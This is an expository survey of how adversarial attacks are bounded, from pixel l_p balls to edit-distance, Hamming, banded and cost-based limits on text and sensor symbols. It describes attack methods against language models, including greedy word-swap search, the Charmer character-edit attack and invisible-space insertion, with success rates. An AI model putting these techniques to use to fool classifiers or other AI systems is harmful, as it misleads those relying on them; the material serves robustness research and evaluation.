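# Limits on how noticeable an adversary's changes to text and other symbol sequences may be

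## Why attacks are limited to small changes, and why symbols make this difficult

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The program correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

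Researchers who study adversarial inputs usually restrict the adversary to changes so small that a person would hardly notice them. For photographs, the restriction is a simple mathematical bound on how much the pixel values may change. Text, sensor codes and other sequences of symbols have no arbitrarily small changes, so researchers have had to limit the adversary in other ways. They cap the number of edits, restrict which symbols may replace which, set thresholds for changes in meaning or appearance, or check whether a statistical test would detect the tampering over time.

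A *perturbation* is the change an adversary makes to an input. The *perturbation set* contains every altered input the adversary may produce from a given original, and the *budget* is the maximum total size of the changes. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs the model originally handled correctly for which an attack finds an allowed change that makes the model fail.

These are all part of a *threat model*, a statement of what the adversary wants and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the adversary's goals (any error, or one particular error), knowledge (from full access to the model's internals to no access) and capabilities, which include the perturbation set.

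An attack's success rate means little unless the reader knows the perturbation set. Enlarging the set cannot make a competent attacker less successful, since every old attack is still available. Yet papers sometimes report that a model holds up better against the attacker with the larger set. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this "hardness inversion" and treats it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, for instance one where the attack algorithm got stuck.

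### The bound on pixels

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour image). Write x for the original and x′ for the altered version. The standard condition is

$$\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \text{where } \|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and ε is the budget. The images that satisfy it form a ball around the original, hence the phrase "l_p ball". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three versions in common use. The l_2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and it can stay small when many pixels each move a little. The l_∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so every pixel may move by up to ε. The l_0 version just counts the pixels that differ.

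Suppose a greyscale image has 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in 255 steps. If an adversary moves all 1,024 pixels up or down by 8 steps each, the change has an l_∞ size of 8/255, about 0.03, and an l_2 size of 32 × 8/255, almost exactly 1. If the adversary instead turns a single black pixel white, both sizes are 1, so the l_2 size is nearly the same as before but the l_∞ size is about thirty times larger. Which of these changes counts as small therefore depends on the norm.

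*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the limited precision of digital images to justify treating a small norm as a stand-in for "a person sees no difference". Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not respond to a change too small for the file to record. The paper's best-known demonstration used an ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of the image encoding after the network converted it to real numbers. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled the original photograph a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

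Such a tiny change is enough because there are so many pixels, and the effects of changing them add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn. With 150,000 inputs and an average weight magnitude of 0.1, an ε of 0.007, too small to see, moves the output by 105.

The storage argument covers only the smallest budgets, and larger ones rest on a claim about human vision. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary l_∞ budget became 8/255, and an image file easily records a change of eight steps. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues themselves used 0.25, arguing that each pixel roughly means "ink" or "no ink" and that people can easily read the altered digits.

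### What the bound does for images

The limit on an adversary's changes keeps the correct answer fixed, keeps the changes unnoticed, and makes attacks and defences comparable. People tend to treat these three purposes as one because a single number roughly serves all of them for images.

Keeping the answer fixed makes automatic testing possible. If everything inside the ball shares the original's label, a computer can try millions of altered images and score each one without asking a person what it shows. Gilmer and colleagues describe this as a way of passing labels from known points to their neighbours. It mostly works at 8/255, though less well than researchers long assumed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model that kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, a record at the time.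 They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled it. From this small study they estimated that about a tenth of all attacked images no longer fitted their original labels, so some of the errors counted by the benchmark are caused by its labels and not by the model.

The norm is only a rough measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone will see that a photograph has shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images the shift is large in every l_p norm. Gilmer and colleagues also point to images that are equally far from an original in l_2 distance, though some look nearly the same as it and others look plainly different. Whether viewers notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have any reason to search for differences. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly.

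The bound has been most useful for comparison. It allows two kinds of measurement, both presented in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019). One fixes ε and tests whether an attack succeeds within it, and the other looks for the smallest change that succeeds. An agreed limit also lets people check whether an attack stayed within it. In 2024 Jie Zhang and colleagues reported an attack that cut the accuracy of one image defence to nearly zero. Fort, who co-designed the defence, then found a bug in the attack, which he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). Each round of the attack stayed within 8/255 of the previous round's image when it should have stayed within 8/255 of the original, so over twenty rounds the total change could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake. With the limit enforced,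 Fort measured an accuracy above 20%, but he used a stronger version of the model than the one Zhang's team had attacked, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Comparing models at a single shared ε can also mislead. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) argues that a ranking of models at one ε may not hold at a slightly larger or smaller one, and proposes plotting robustness over a range of budgets.

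### What goes wrong with symbols

The smallest possible change to a sentence is one whole symbol. Michel, Li and colleagues observe in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that a reader can generally perceive a change to even a single word or character. Morris and colleagues make the stronger claim that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. An attack on text therefore cannot combine many invisible changes, as the attack on the panda image does.

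Text also has no obvious distance to bound. A language model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a number from its vocabulary list. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so an l_2 or l_∞ bound on them is meaningless. Token 5,000 is no closer in meaning to token 5,001 than to token 31,000, and reshuffling the list would change the numerical distances without changing any sentence.

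The l_0 count does survive, since it asks only whether a position has changed. But it is very blunt. Some of the translation models that Michel and colleagues tested had a vocabulary of 40,000 words. A ten-word sentence then has 399,990 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one word, and the count puts every one of them at distance 1, harmless synonyms and flat contradictions alike. (Inserting a word also pushes all the later ones out of place, which is why text researchers often prefer edit distance, the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another.)

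A small change can also make a sentence contradict the original. Changing one letter turns "The bridge is now safe" into "The bridge is not safe". Michel and colleagues give the pair "he's very friendly" and "he's very adversarial". A model should change its output between such sentences, but an evaluation based only on the number of changed words would record a successful attack.

A pixel bound keeps changes hard to notice and also preserves the correct answer, but a change to text may do only one of these. In the bridge sentence, a hurried reader could easily miss that "not" has been replaced with "now", yet the replacement reverses the correct answer. Anyone can see that something is off in "The brigde is now saef", but its meaning is intact. No single limit on the number of changed characters will classify both examples correctly for both noticeability and meaning.

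Language models represent each token as a vector, and words with related meanings tend to have nearby vectors, so the distance between vectors gives a rough measure of how much a substitution changes the meaning. Michel and colleagues used this distance in their attacks on translation systems, allowing a word to change only into one of its ten nearest neighbours. The attacked sentences resembled the originals more than when any word could replace any other. But in one French sentence, "pourquoi" (why) became "interrogez" (interrogate), which is related to asking questions but cannot replace "why". An adversary who has to submit actual text also cannot use the points between word vectors, because those points do not correspond to any word.

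*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (Raina and Gales, 2023) writes the usual compromise in the same form as the image condition, G(x, x̃) ≤ ε, where x̃ is the altered text. G is a proxy, an automatic measure used in place of human judgement. A popular choice turns both texts into vectors with a neural network and measures the angle between them. The resemblance to the l_p ball is slightly misleading, because a pixel difference can be computed exactly from two files, whereas G is one network's estimate of how far the meaning has moved. When that estimate is too low, the perturbation set can include sentences that it should exclude.

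Different researchers also choose different proxies and thresholds, which makes their results hard to compare. TextFooler and GeneticAttack are two well-known attacks that swap words for synonyms, and TextFooler had the higher reported success rate. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits, GeneticAttack's method succeeded more often. TextFooler's earlier advantage had come from looser rules about what counted as a synonym.

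### Do real attackers need to hide?

Gilmer and colleagues doubted the assumption behind all of this work, that the adversary has to keep the change small. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have and looked for a real product or service that fitted each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Case that fits |
|---|---|
| A given original, with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| A given original, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
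| Any input that looks or sounds genuine to a person | A command to a voice assistant hidden in an innocent-sounding advertisement |
| Any input that carries the required payload | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The empty place in the first row is central to Gilmer and colleagues' criticism, because that row most closely matches the l_p ball. People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping. Malware has to run, but its author has no reason to keep it close to an existing malicious file. The usual example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a stop sign that had been knocked over, an attack that requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

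They also tested attacks that ignore the ball. The strongest defence at the time for handwritten digits was designed for l_∞ changes of up to 0.3. They changed only the background pixels, by any amount, so that every digit stayed legible, and the defended model classified none of them correctly. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

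Carlini and colleagues in effect replied the following year. Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers and of the one with the panda, so the disagreement was partly among the people who had set the rules. They conceded that the l_p threat model is very limited and does not match real threats, but argued first that it makes claims about defences falsifiable. If a defence does not state which changes it should withstand, either no experiment can refute it or any experiment can, since an adversary without limits could replace the picture with a different one. They added that a model which fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers as well. *RobustBench* (2020), a standardised benchmark for image defences, makes the same point with the phrase "necessary but not sufficient".

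That seems right as far as it goes, except for altered images that no longer show what their label says. It is also compatible with most of the criticism. Gilmer and colleagues wanted rules based on actual attackers, and they exempted an older spam study that had capped the number of changed features and given a realistic reason for the cap. They also admitted that nobody has an obvious function for deciding whether a change preserves content. Their argument weakens the assumption that a change must go unnoticed, but not the need to hold the correct answer fixed or the need for a common yardstick. For example, a spammer may not care whether a message looks odd, but the message still has to work as an advertisement.

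Some attacks have no fixed right answer to preserve. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a size limit made sense for image classifiers because the right output depended on the original input. Changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog doesn't show that the classifier made a mistake. With a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful text, the output is wrong whatever the prompt was, so there is no original to stay close to. Researchers almost always leave the adversary unlimited in such cases, and Rando and colleagues think this has made progress harder to measure. They add that even the older problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved. Limits on the size of a change make sense for tasks such as classifying a review, translating a sentence or acting on a sensor reading, where the original input determines what the model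 should do.

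## Limits that count the changes

The simplest limit on an adversary who changes symbols is a cap on the number of changes. The *Hamming distance* between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The *edit distance*, also called the Levenshtein distance, counts insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, so it also works when the lengths differ.

The words "stop" and "tops" differ at all four positions, so their Hamming distance is 4. Their edit distance is only 2, because one can delete the "s" at the front and add it at the end. For sequences of equal length, the edit distance never exceeds the Hamming distance, because one can always substitute every mismatched symbol. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a budget of one change,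 both limits allow the same texts of the original length. With a larger budget, a limit on edit distance can allow texts that a limit on Hamming distance excludes.

### Computing the edit distance

Trying every possible series of edits would take far too long, but there is a shortcut that builds the answer up from shorter pieces. Let D(i, j) be the edit distance between the first i symbols of x and the first j symbols of y. Turning i symbols into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. For all other cells

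$$D(i,j)=\min\big\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[x_i\neq y_j]\,\big\}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two symbols differ and 0 if they match. The three options are to delete the last symbol of x, to insert the last symbol of y, or to pair the two symbols up, which is free when they are the same. Here is the full table for "stop" and "tops":

| | (nothing) | t | o | p | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
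| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **s** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **t** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **o** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **p** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The cell in row "t" and column "t" compares "st" with "t". Their last letters match, so the cell copies the 1 diagonally above it, which counts the deletion of "s". The letters "o" and "p" also match, so the 1 continues unchanged down the diagonal. The last cell adds 1 for inserting the final "s", which gives 2.

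(Under these rules the misspelling "brigde" is two edits away from "bridge". A common variant counts swapping two neighbouring letters as a single edit.)

Doubling the length of both texts quadruples the number of cells. According to *Edit Distance Approximation* (Gorbachev, 2026), no known exact algorithm does fundamentally better, though in October 2026 OpenAI released a method that approximates the distance as closely as one likes in nearly linear time. OpenAI has also refuted a conjecture that theorists had used to argue that exact computation needs roughly quadratic time. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) rebuilds that argument on a different assumption. These results matter little for attacks on a sentence or a page. To check whether a change stays within a budget of k edits, a program only has to fill in the cells within k steps of the diagonal, because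 any route through the other cells costs more than k edits.

### How many texts a budget allows

Take a text of n words and a vocabulary of V words. To make a text that differs from it in exactly i places, choose which i positions to change, which one can do in C(n, i) ways, and then choose one of the V − 1 other words for each. Adding these up for every number of changes from 0 to k gives the size of the Hamming ball, the set of all texts within distance k:

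$$|B_k|=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(V-1)^i$$

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word text has 20 × 29,999 = 599,980 variants that differ from it in exactly one word. There are 190 pairs of positions, so 190 × 29,999², or about 1.7 × 10¹¹, variants differ in exactly two. With three changes the number is about 3 × 10¹⁶. An attacker who can test a thousand texts per second could test all the one-word changes in ten minutes, but would need more than five years for the two-word changes.

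A limit of one character edit allows far fewer altered texts than a limit of one changed word. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues show that a text of L characters has at most (2L + 1)(A + 1) neighbours within one edit, where A is the size of the alphabet. For a sentence of 110 characters written in 26 letters and the space, this bound is 6,188, about a hundredth of the number of one-word changes. Two edits allow at most about 39 million texts.

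Allowing one more changed word greatly multiplies the attacker's options, and most of the new ones are nonsense. Restricting which replacements are permitted reduces the options much more than it might seem to. If each word of a 20-word text has only 15 permitted replacements, 300 texts differ from the original in one word and 42,750 in two.

### Fixed numbers, percentages and units

A budget can be a fixed number of changes or a share of the text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) lists typical fixed budgets of 1 to 5 token substitutions, or 1 to 10 token edits of any kind. Percentages are common for whole documents, and the limits for attacks from the late 2010s ranged from 5% to 50% of the words.

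The choice between a percentage and a fixed number of changes matters a lot when texts vary in length. A limit of 20% allows four changes in a 20-word sentence and a hundred in a 500-word email. Four changes would alter less than 1% of the email, which may be too little to change the output of a classifier that adds up evidence from the whole text. But a reader who notices one strange word may become suspicious however long the email is. A fixed limit also stops restricting the adversary when texts are very short. Ten character edits can turn "very good" into "dreadful", or into any other string of up to ten characters.

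A percentage can also mean several things. *ByteMark* (2026) tests whether a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in machine-written text, survives two kinds of editing at a rate of 15%. One test deletes each word with probability 0.15, so the number of deletions varies from text to text. The other inserts a fixed number of random tokens, 15% of the text's token count rounded down. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) draws a random number of tokens and changes one character in each, so the share of altered characters is well below the share of altered tokens. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacks language models that review scientific papers, reports that word-swapping attacks changed about 7% to 14% of the characters, but it counts only the sentences that the attack changed, so the figure for the whole paper would be lower.

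Even without percentages, the same change can be small in one unit and large in another:

| Change | Character edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| "film" to "films" | 1 | 1 |
| "film" to "movie" | 5 | 1 |
| "film" to "fi lm" | 1 | 2 |

Model tokens are a third unit, and the count depends on how a particular model splits text. A common word is often a single token, but a misspelled version may be split into several. This matters because the model receives text as a sequence of tokens. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested 16 kinds of character-level change on three models and found that the share of right answers lost closely followed the growth in the number of tokens (the rank correlations were between 0.93 and 0.96). One model lost 72% of its right answers when an invisible space was added after every character, which a character count would record as one change per character even though a reader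 would see none.

### How an attacker searches the ball

An attacker cannot test every allowed text, so most attacks on text are *greedy*. The attacker tries each possible single change, keeps the one that most increases the model's error, and repeats this on the altered text until the model fails or the limit on changes is reached. With 20 words, 15 replacements for each, and a limit of five changes, this takes at most 1,500 tests, whereas testing every text with exactly five changes would take almost 12 billion.

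Greedy search can miss the best combination of changes. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) partly addresses how much worse its result can be than the best one. Let f(S) be the highest score that the attacker can get for the wrong label by changing only the words at the positions in S. The task is to find the S with at most m positions that maximizes f(S). The paper shows that this is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

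The problem becomes easier if f is *submodular*, which is a precise way of saying that it has diminishing returns. Adding a position x to a small set X must help at least as much as adding it to a larger set Y that contains X:

$$f(X\cup\{x\})-f(X)\;\ge\; f(Y\cup\{x\})-f(Y)$$

Also, f never falls as S grows, because the attacker can leave a word alone. Together with diminishing returns, this guarantees that greedy search gets at least 63% of the best possible gain from m positions. At each round, adding all m of the best positions would close the gap between the current score and the best score that any m positions could reach. With diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them closes 1/m of it or more, and the greedy choice does no worse. After m rounds, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap is left, which is always below 1/e, or about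 37%.

That guarantee applies to the wrong label's score and doesn't ensure that the attack succeeds. Suppose the wrong label starts at 0.1, needs 0.5 to win, and could reach 0.7 with the best changes. Greedy search is only guaranteed to reach about 0.48, so its failure doesn't prove that the model is safe within the budget.

Lei and colleagues state that f is submodular for two simplified kinds of neural network. One is a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. The result requires this memory to be a single number, the weights on it to be positive, and the function that updates it to flatten out as its input grows. This flattening produces the diminishing returns.

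The other is a convolutional network, which scores short windows of neighbouring words and keeps the highest score. Here the theorem requires that the windows don't overlap, that the final weights are not negative, and that every permitted replacement raises the scores. But it seems to be wrong as stated once a window covers more than one word. For example, a four-word text might have two windows of two words, scoring 0 and 1, where replacing either word in the first window adds 1 to that window's score. The network keeps the higher score, which starts at 1. Replacing one word in the first window leaves it at 1, but replacing both raises it to 2. The second replacement gains more than the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Greedy search gets stuck here because neither replacement raises the network's score by itself.

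The recurrent network attacked in the experiments had 512 memory units instead of one, so the theorem doesn't cover it either. I'd put more weight on the experiments than on the theorem.

Experiments compared plain greedy search with a version guided by the model's gradient, which measures how quickly the score would change if a word's vector moved slightly. The gradient-guided attack picks the five words with the largest gradients and tries combinations of replacements for them, so it can find pairs of changes that only work together. With a budget of 5% of the words in a Yelp review, it fooled a convolutional network on 20.7% of reviews, compared with 12.7% for plain greedy search. With a 20% budget, the figures were 55.9% and 45.0%. On news articles, the larger budget helped the gradient-guided attack much less, raising its success rate from 39.7% to 45.4%. The success rate therefore depends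 on the search method and the kind of text as well as the budget.

### A character-level attack from 2024

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented Charmer, a greedy attack that limits the edit distance in characters. The paper challenged the view, held by many researchers by the early 2020s, that misspellings were a weak attack that a spelling corrector could handle.

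Charmer first adds an empty slot before the first character and after every character, so that "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_". Every single-character edit is then a replacement at one of these 11 places. Filling an empty slot inserts a character, emptying a filled one deletes a character, and swapping one character for another is a substitution.

The attack then ranks the places by putting a space in each one in turn (or removing the space if there already is one) and measuring how much this raises the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the right one. The model fails when this difference rises above zero. Charmer takes the 20 highest-ranked places, tries every character of the alphabet in each, and keeps the most damaging edit. If the model still answers correctly, the attack ranks all the places again in the altered sentence and makes another edit, up to a limit of 10, or 20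 for the longer news texts.

The ranking reduces the number of queries to the model. The film-review sentences in the experiments had about 214 places for an edit on average, so with an alphabet of 60 characters, testing every possible single edit would take about 13,000 queries, while Charmer needs about 1,400.

On those film reviews, Charmer fooled BERT, a language model from 2018, every time, with an average of 1.5 character edits. A single edit was enough in 64% of cases. The synonym attack TextFooler succeeded on 95% of the reviews and changed 17 characters on average. A faster version of Charmer that tried only one place per round fooled Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, on 95% of the reviews with about 2.6 edits. Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

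The test of the spelling defences has held up better. Their designers had assumed that an attacker would follow five rules: never edit the same word twice, leave the first letter of each word alone, leave the last letter alone, skip words of fewer than four characters, and use only lowercase English letters. Charmer was tested against a defence that maps words and their likely misspellings to a shared code. It succeeded on 1% of the reviews when it obeyed all five rules, 5% when it dropped only the rule against editing a word twice, and 98% when it dropped only the lowercase-letter rule, which among other things had kept it from adding or removing spaces. The maximum number of edits was the same throughout, so the defence had depended almost entirely on restricting where the attacker could make edits and which characters it could use.

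### Few edits can change a lot

Inserting the single word "not" into "The patient is allergic to penicillin" reverses its meaning. The faithful paraphrase "Penicillin gives this patient an allergic reaction" is six word edits from the original. That is nearly the maximum for a seven-word sentence, since any seven-word sentence, on any subject, is at most seven edits away. A limit that allows the paraphrase therefore also allows the reversal and a vast number of unrelated sentences.

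Attackers can also use paraphrases, which a word count doesn't measure sensibly, so Lei and colleagues limited them separately by counting sentences. Changing 10% of the words in Yelp reviews fooled their recurrent network about 5% of the time, but almost 60% of the time if the attack could first paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences.

The number of changes also does not predict how hard an input is for a model. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied typos and filler words at the same 10% rate, and the typos consistently lowered accuracy while the filler words made little difference. Paraphrases by a language model can change much of the wording, but *Brittlebench* (2026) found that they did comparatively little harm and sometimes helped.

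Researchers who limit the number of edits often add other rules. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes a rule against character edits that create new English words. It blocks changing "now" to "not" but permits misspelling "bridge" as "brigde". An attacker allowed four character edits can still reverse a sentence's meaning by deleting an existing "not" and a space, because the deletion creates no new word.

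*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) goes beyond counting edits in its study of robots that follow written instructions. The attacker alters an instruction to make the robot do something other than the original task. A cap on character edits only keeps the altered instruction close to the original. Three more checks require it to be proper language, to contain no hint of the attacker's goal, and to still express the original task.

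Counting edits works better when the wording itself matters. Cooper and colleagues use it to measure how much a language model can reproduce of the text it was trained on. They give the model 50 tokens of a passage and estimate the probability that it continues with the next 50, either exactly or within five token edits. For the largest OLMo 2 model they tested, at least 2.57% of a sample of Wikipedia passages passed their probability threshold of one in a thousand when they allowed the edits, compared with 1.42% for exact copies. For the largest Llama 2 model, 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* passed only with the edits, and in some of these the only difference was a space next to a dash. That space would hardly matter to someone concerned about copying, so a small edit distance is a suitable test of similarity here.

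Counting changes is also convenient for proofs. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that E token edits can move the summary its watermark detector uses by at most an amount proportional to E divided by the square root of the text's length. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes text classifiers trained so that each character edit can shift their scores only by a bounded amount. This bound can be used to certify that no attack within a given edit distance succeeds.

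## Limits on which symbol may replace which: bands and costs

A cap on the number of changes treats changing a thermometer reading from 20 degrees to 21 the same as changing it from 20 to 90. A *substitution matrix* distinguishes these changes. It is a table with a row for each original symbol and a column for each possible replacement, and each entry gives whether the adversary may make that replacement, what it costs, or how probable it is. A synonym list is a substitution matrix for words, with a few allowed entries in each row.

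Suppose a sensor reports whole numbers from −3 to 3, and the adversary may shift any reading by at most one level. With 1 for allowed and 0 for forbidden, the matrix is:

| Original | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **−2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **−1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
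| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A *banded perturbation* of width w may replace symbol i with symbol j only if |i − j| ≤ w. In a matrix where a one in row i, column j marks an allowed replacement, the ones form a band along the diagonal.

"Banded" is not a settled name for such attacks. Coding theorists, who study how to store and send data despite errors, call errors with the same structure "limited magnitude" errors. *New Results on Limited Magnitude Error Correcting Codes* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses flash memory as its main example. Each memory cell holds one of several charge levels, and the common faults shift it by only a few levels. The paper's definition lets a symbol rise by at most k₂ levels or fall by at most k₁, and caps the number of changed symbols at t. The values of k₁ and k₂ can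 differ because some faults shift the level in only one direction, as when a cell leaks charge and its level drifts down.

### The link with pixels, and where it breaks

Pixel brightness is an ordered alphabet of 256 symbols, so the customary l_∞ budget of 8/255 is a band of width 8. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) still applies this budget, to models that take both images and text, but does not claim that the changes are invisible.

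Like the l_∞ ball, a band limits the change at each position but not how many positions change. The two are less alike when the alphabet is small. A limit of eight steps out of 255 is about 3% of the brightness range, but on the seven-level sensor, the smallest band that allows any change is one step, or a sixth of the range.

A band also needs symbols with a real order, such as sensor levels, star ratings or doses. Suppose a file codes the blood groups A, B, AB and O as 1, 2, 3 and 4. A band of width 1 lets A become B but not O. If the file coded them in the order A, O, B, AB instead, the same band would let A become O but not B. The token numbers of a language model have the same problem.

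Even when symbols have a real order, the numerical difference between them can be misleading. Compass headings of 359 and 0 degrees are next to each other, but subtracting them gives 359, so the distance has to be measured around the circle. Equal steps may also differ in importance. If an alarm sounds at level 2, a shift from 1 to 2 sets it off, while a shift from −3 to −2 does not.

### Ten readings and two hypotheses

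A small example shows how much a band can take away from an attacker. A monitoring program uses ten readings to choose between hypothesis A (a pump is failing) and hypothesis B (it is fine). The readings are

3, 3, 1, 0, 2, −1, 1, −2, 0, 1

and they sum to 8. The program works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. It starts at zero, meaning that both are equally likely, and each unit in the readings adds 0.5. The ten readings therefore give +4, or odds of about 55 to 1 that the pump is failing.

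An attacker who wants the program to favour B has to make the log-odds negative. The sum must therefore fall by at least 9, since a fall of 8 only brings it to zero. With a band of width 1, each change lowers the sum by at most 1, so the attacker needs nine changes, and even then the odds are only about 1.6 to 1 in favour of B. Without a band, the attacker can change the two 3s to −3. Those two changes lower the sum by 12 and bring the log-odds to −2, or odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of B.

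For widths in between, the number of changes needed is 9/w, rounded up:

| Width of the band | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (no limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes needed | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The band also reduces the number of altered sequences. Take ten readings that all lie in the interior of the scale, so that each has a neighbour on both sides, and allow at most two changes. With the band there are two replacements per reading, and without it there are six:

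$$1+10\cdot 2+45\cdot 2^2=201, \qquad 1+10\cdot 6+45\cdot 6^2=1{,}681$$

The band cuts the number of possible sequences from 1,681 to 201, or to 164 for the pump data, where the two 3s can only move down. This cut is modest compared with those for word substitutions, but it removes the damaging sequences, so no banded attack with two changes can bring the log-odds below +3.

A band without a cap on the number of changes offers much less protection. The attacker can lower all ten readings by one level, and the log-odds fall to −1. This reverses the conclusion because the average reading, 0.8, is smaller than the width of the band. A thousand readings with the same average would be just as vulnerable if the attacker could lower them all. If the average were 1.2, no attack with a band of width 1 could reverse the conclusion, however many readings it changed. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear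 model, many small pixel changes likewise add up to a large effect.

A band makes it possible to repair changes when someone can choose which sequences to store or send. If the sensor reports only −3, 0 or 3, a receiver can undo any change of one level by rounding to the nearest of the three, but each reading then carries about 1.6 bits of information instead of 2.8. The codes that Yuan and colleagues study sacrifice less capacity when few symbols change. With ten cells, for example, one can store only sequences for which the sum 1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + 10·x₁₀ is a multiple of 21. If one cell then shifts by one level, the remainder after dividing the sum by 21 identifies the cell and the direction. A remainder of 4 means that cell 4 rose, and 17 means that it fell. Each of the twenty possible errors has its own remainder. To correct a shift of up to six levels either way in one cell, the divisor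 would have to be at least 121.

### Paying for each replacement

A cost function c(o, o′) assigns a price to replacing o with o′, and the adversary may choose any changes whose total price is within a budget B:

$$\sum_i c(x_i,x'_i)\le B$$

This covers the simpler limits as special cases. If every replacement costs 1, the total is the Hamming distance. If replacements inside a band are free and all others have an infinite price, only the band remains. Other prices steer the attacker towards many small changes or a few large ones, as the two attacks on the pump readings show:

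| Price of a change | Nine shifts of one level | Two changes from 3 to −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per change | 9 | 2 |
| Number of levels | 9 | 12 |
| Number of levels, squared | 9 | 72 |

It also matters whether the limit counts every altered reading or each kind of reading only once. If an attacker rewires a sensor to show 0 whenever it should show 1, that may count as one change even though it alters three of the ten pump readings. Five such rewirings, each shifting one kind of reading by one level, lower the sum by 9, which would otherwise take nine separate changes.

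*Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) uses this second kind of cost. In its main scenario, a robot intruder navigates by coloured beacons, and the defenders of a site swap the colours beforehand so that it walks to a guard tower instead of an ammunition store. The defenders know the rules by which the robot picks its moves. They choose a fixed map α that replaces each observation o with α(o) for the whole run, at a total cost equal to the sum of c(o, α(o)) over all kinds of observation, and try to maximize the probability that the robot reaches the tower.

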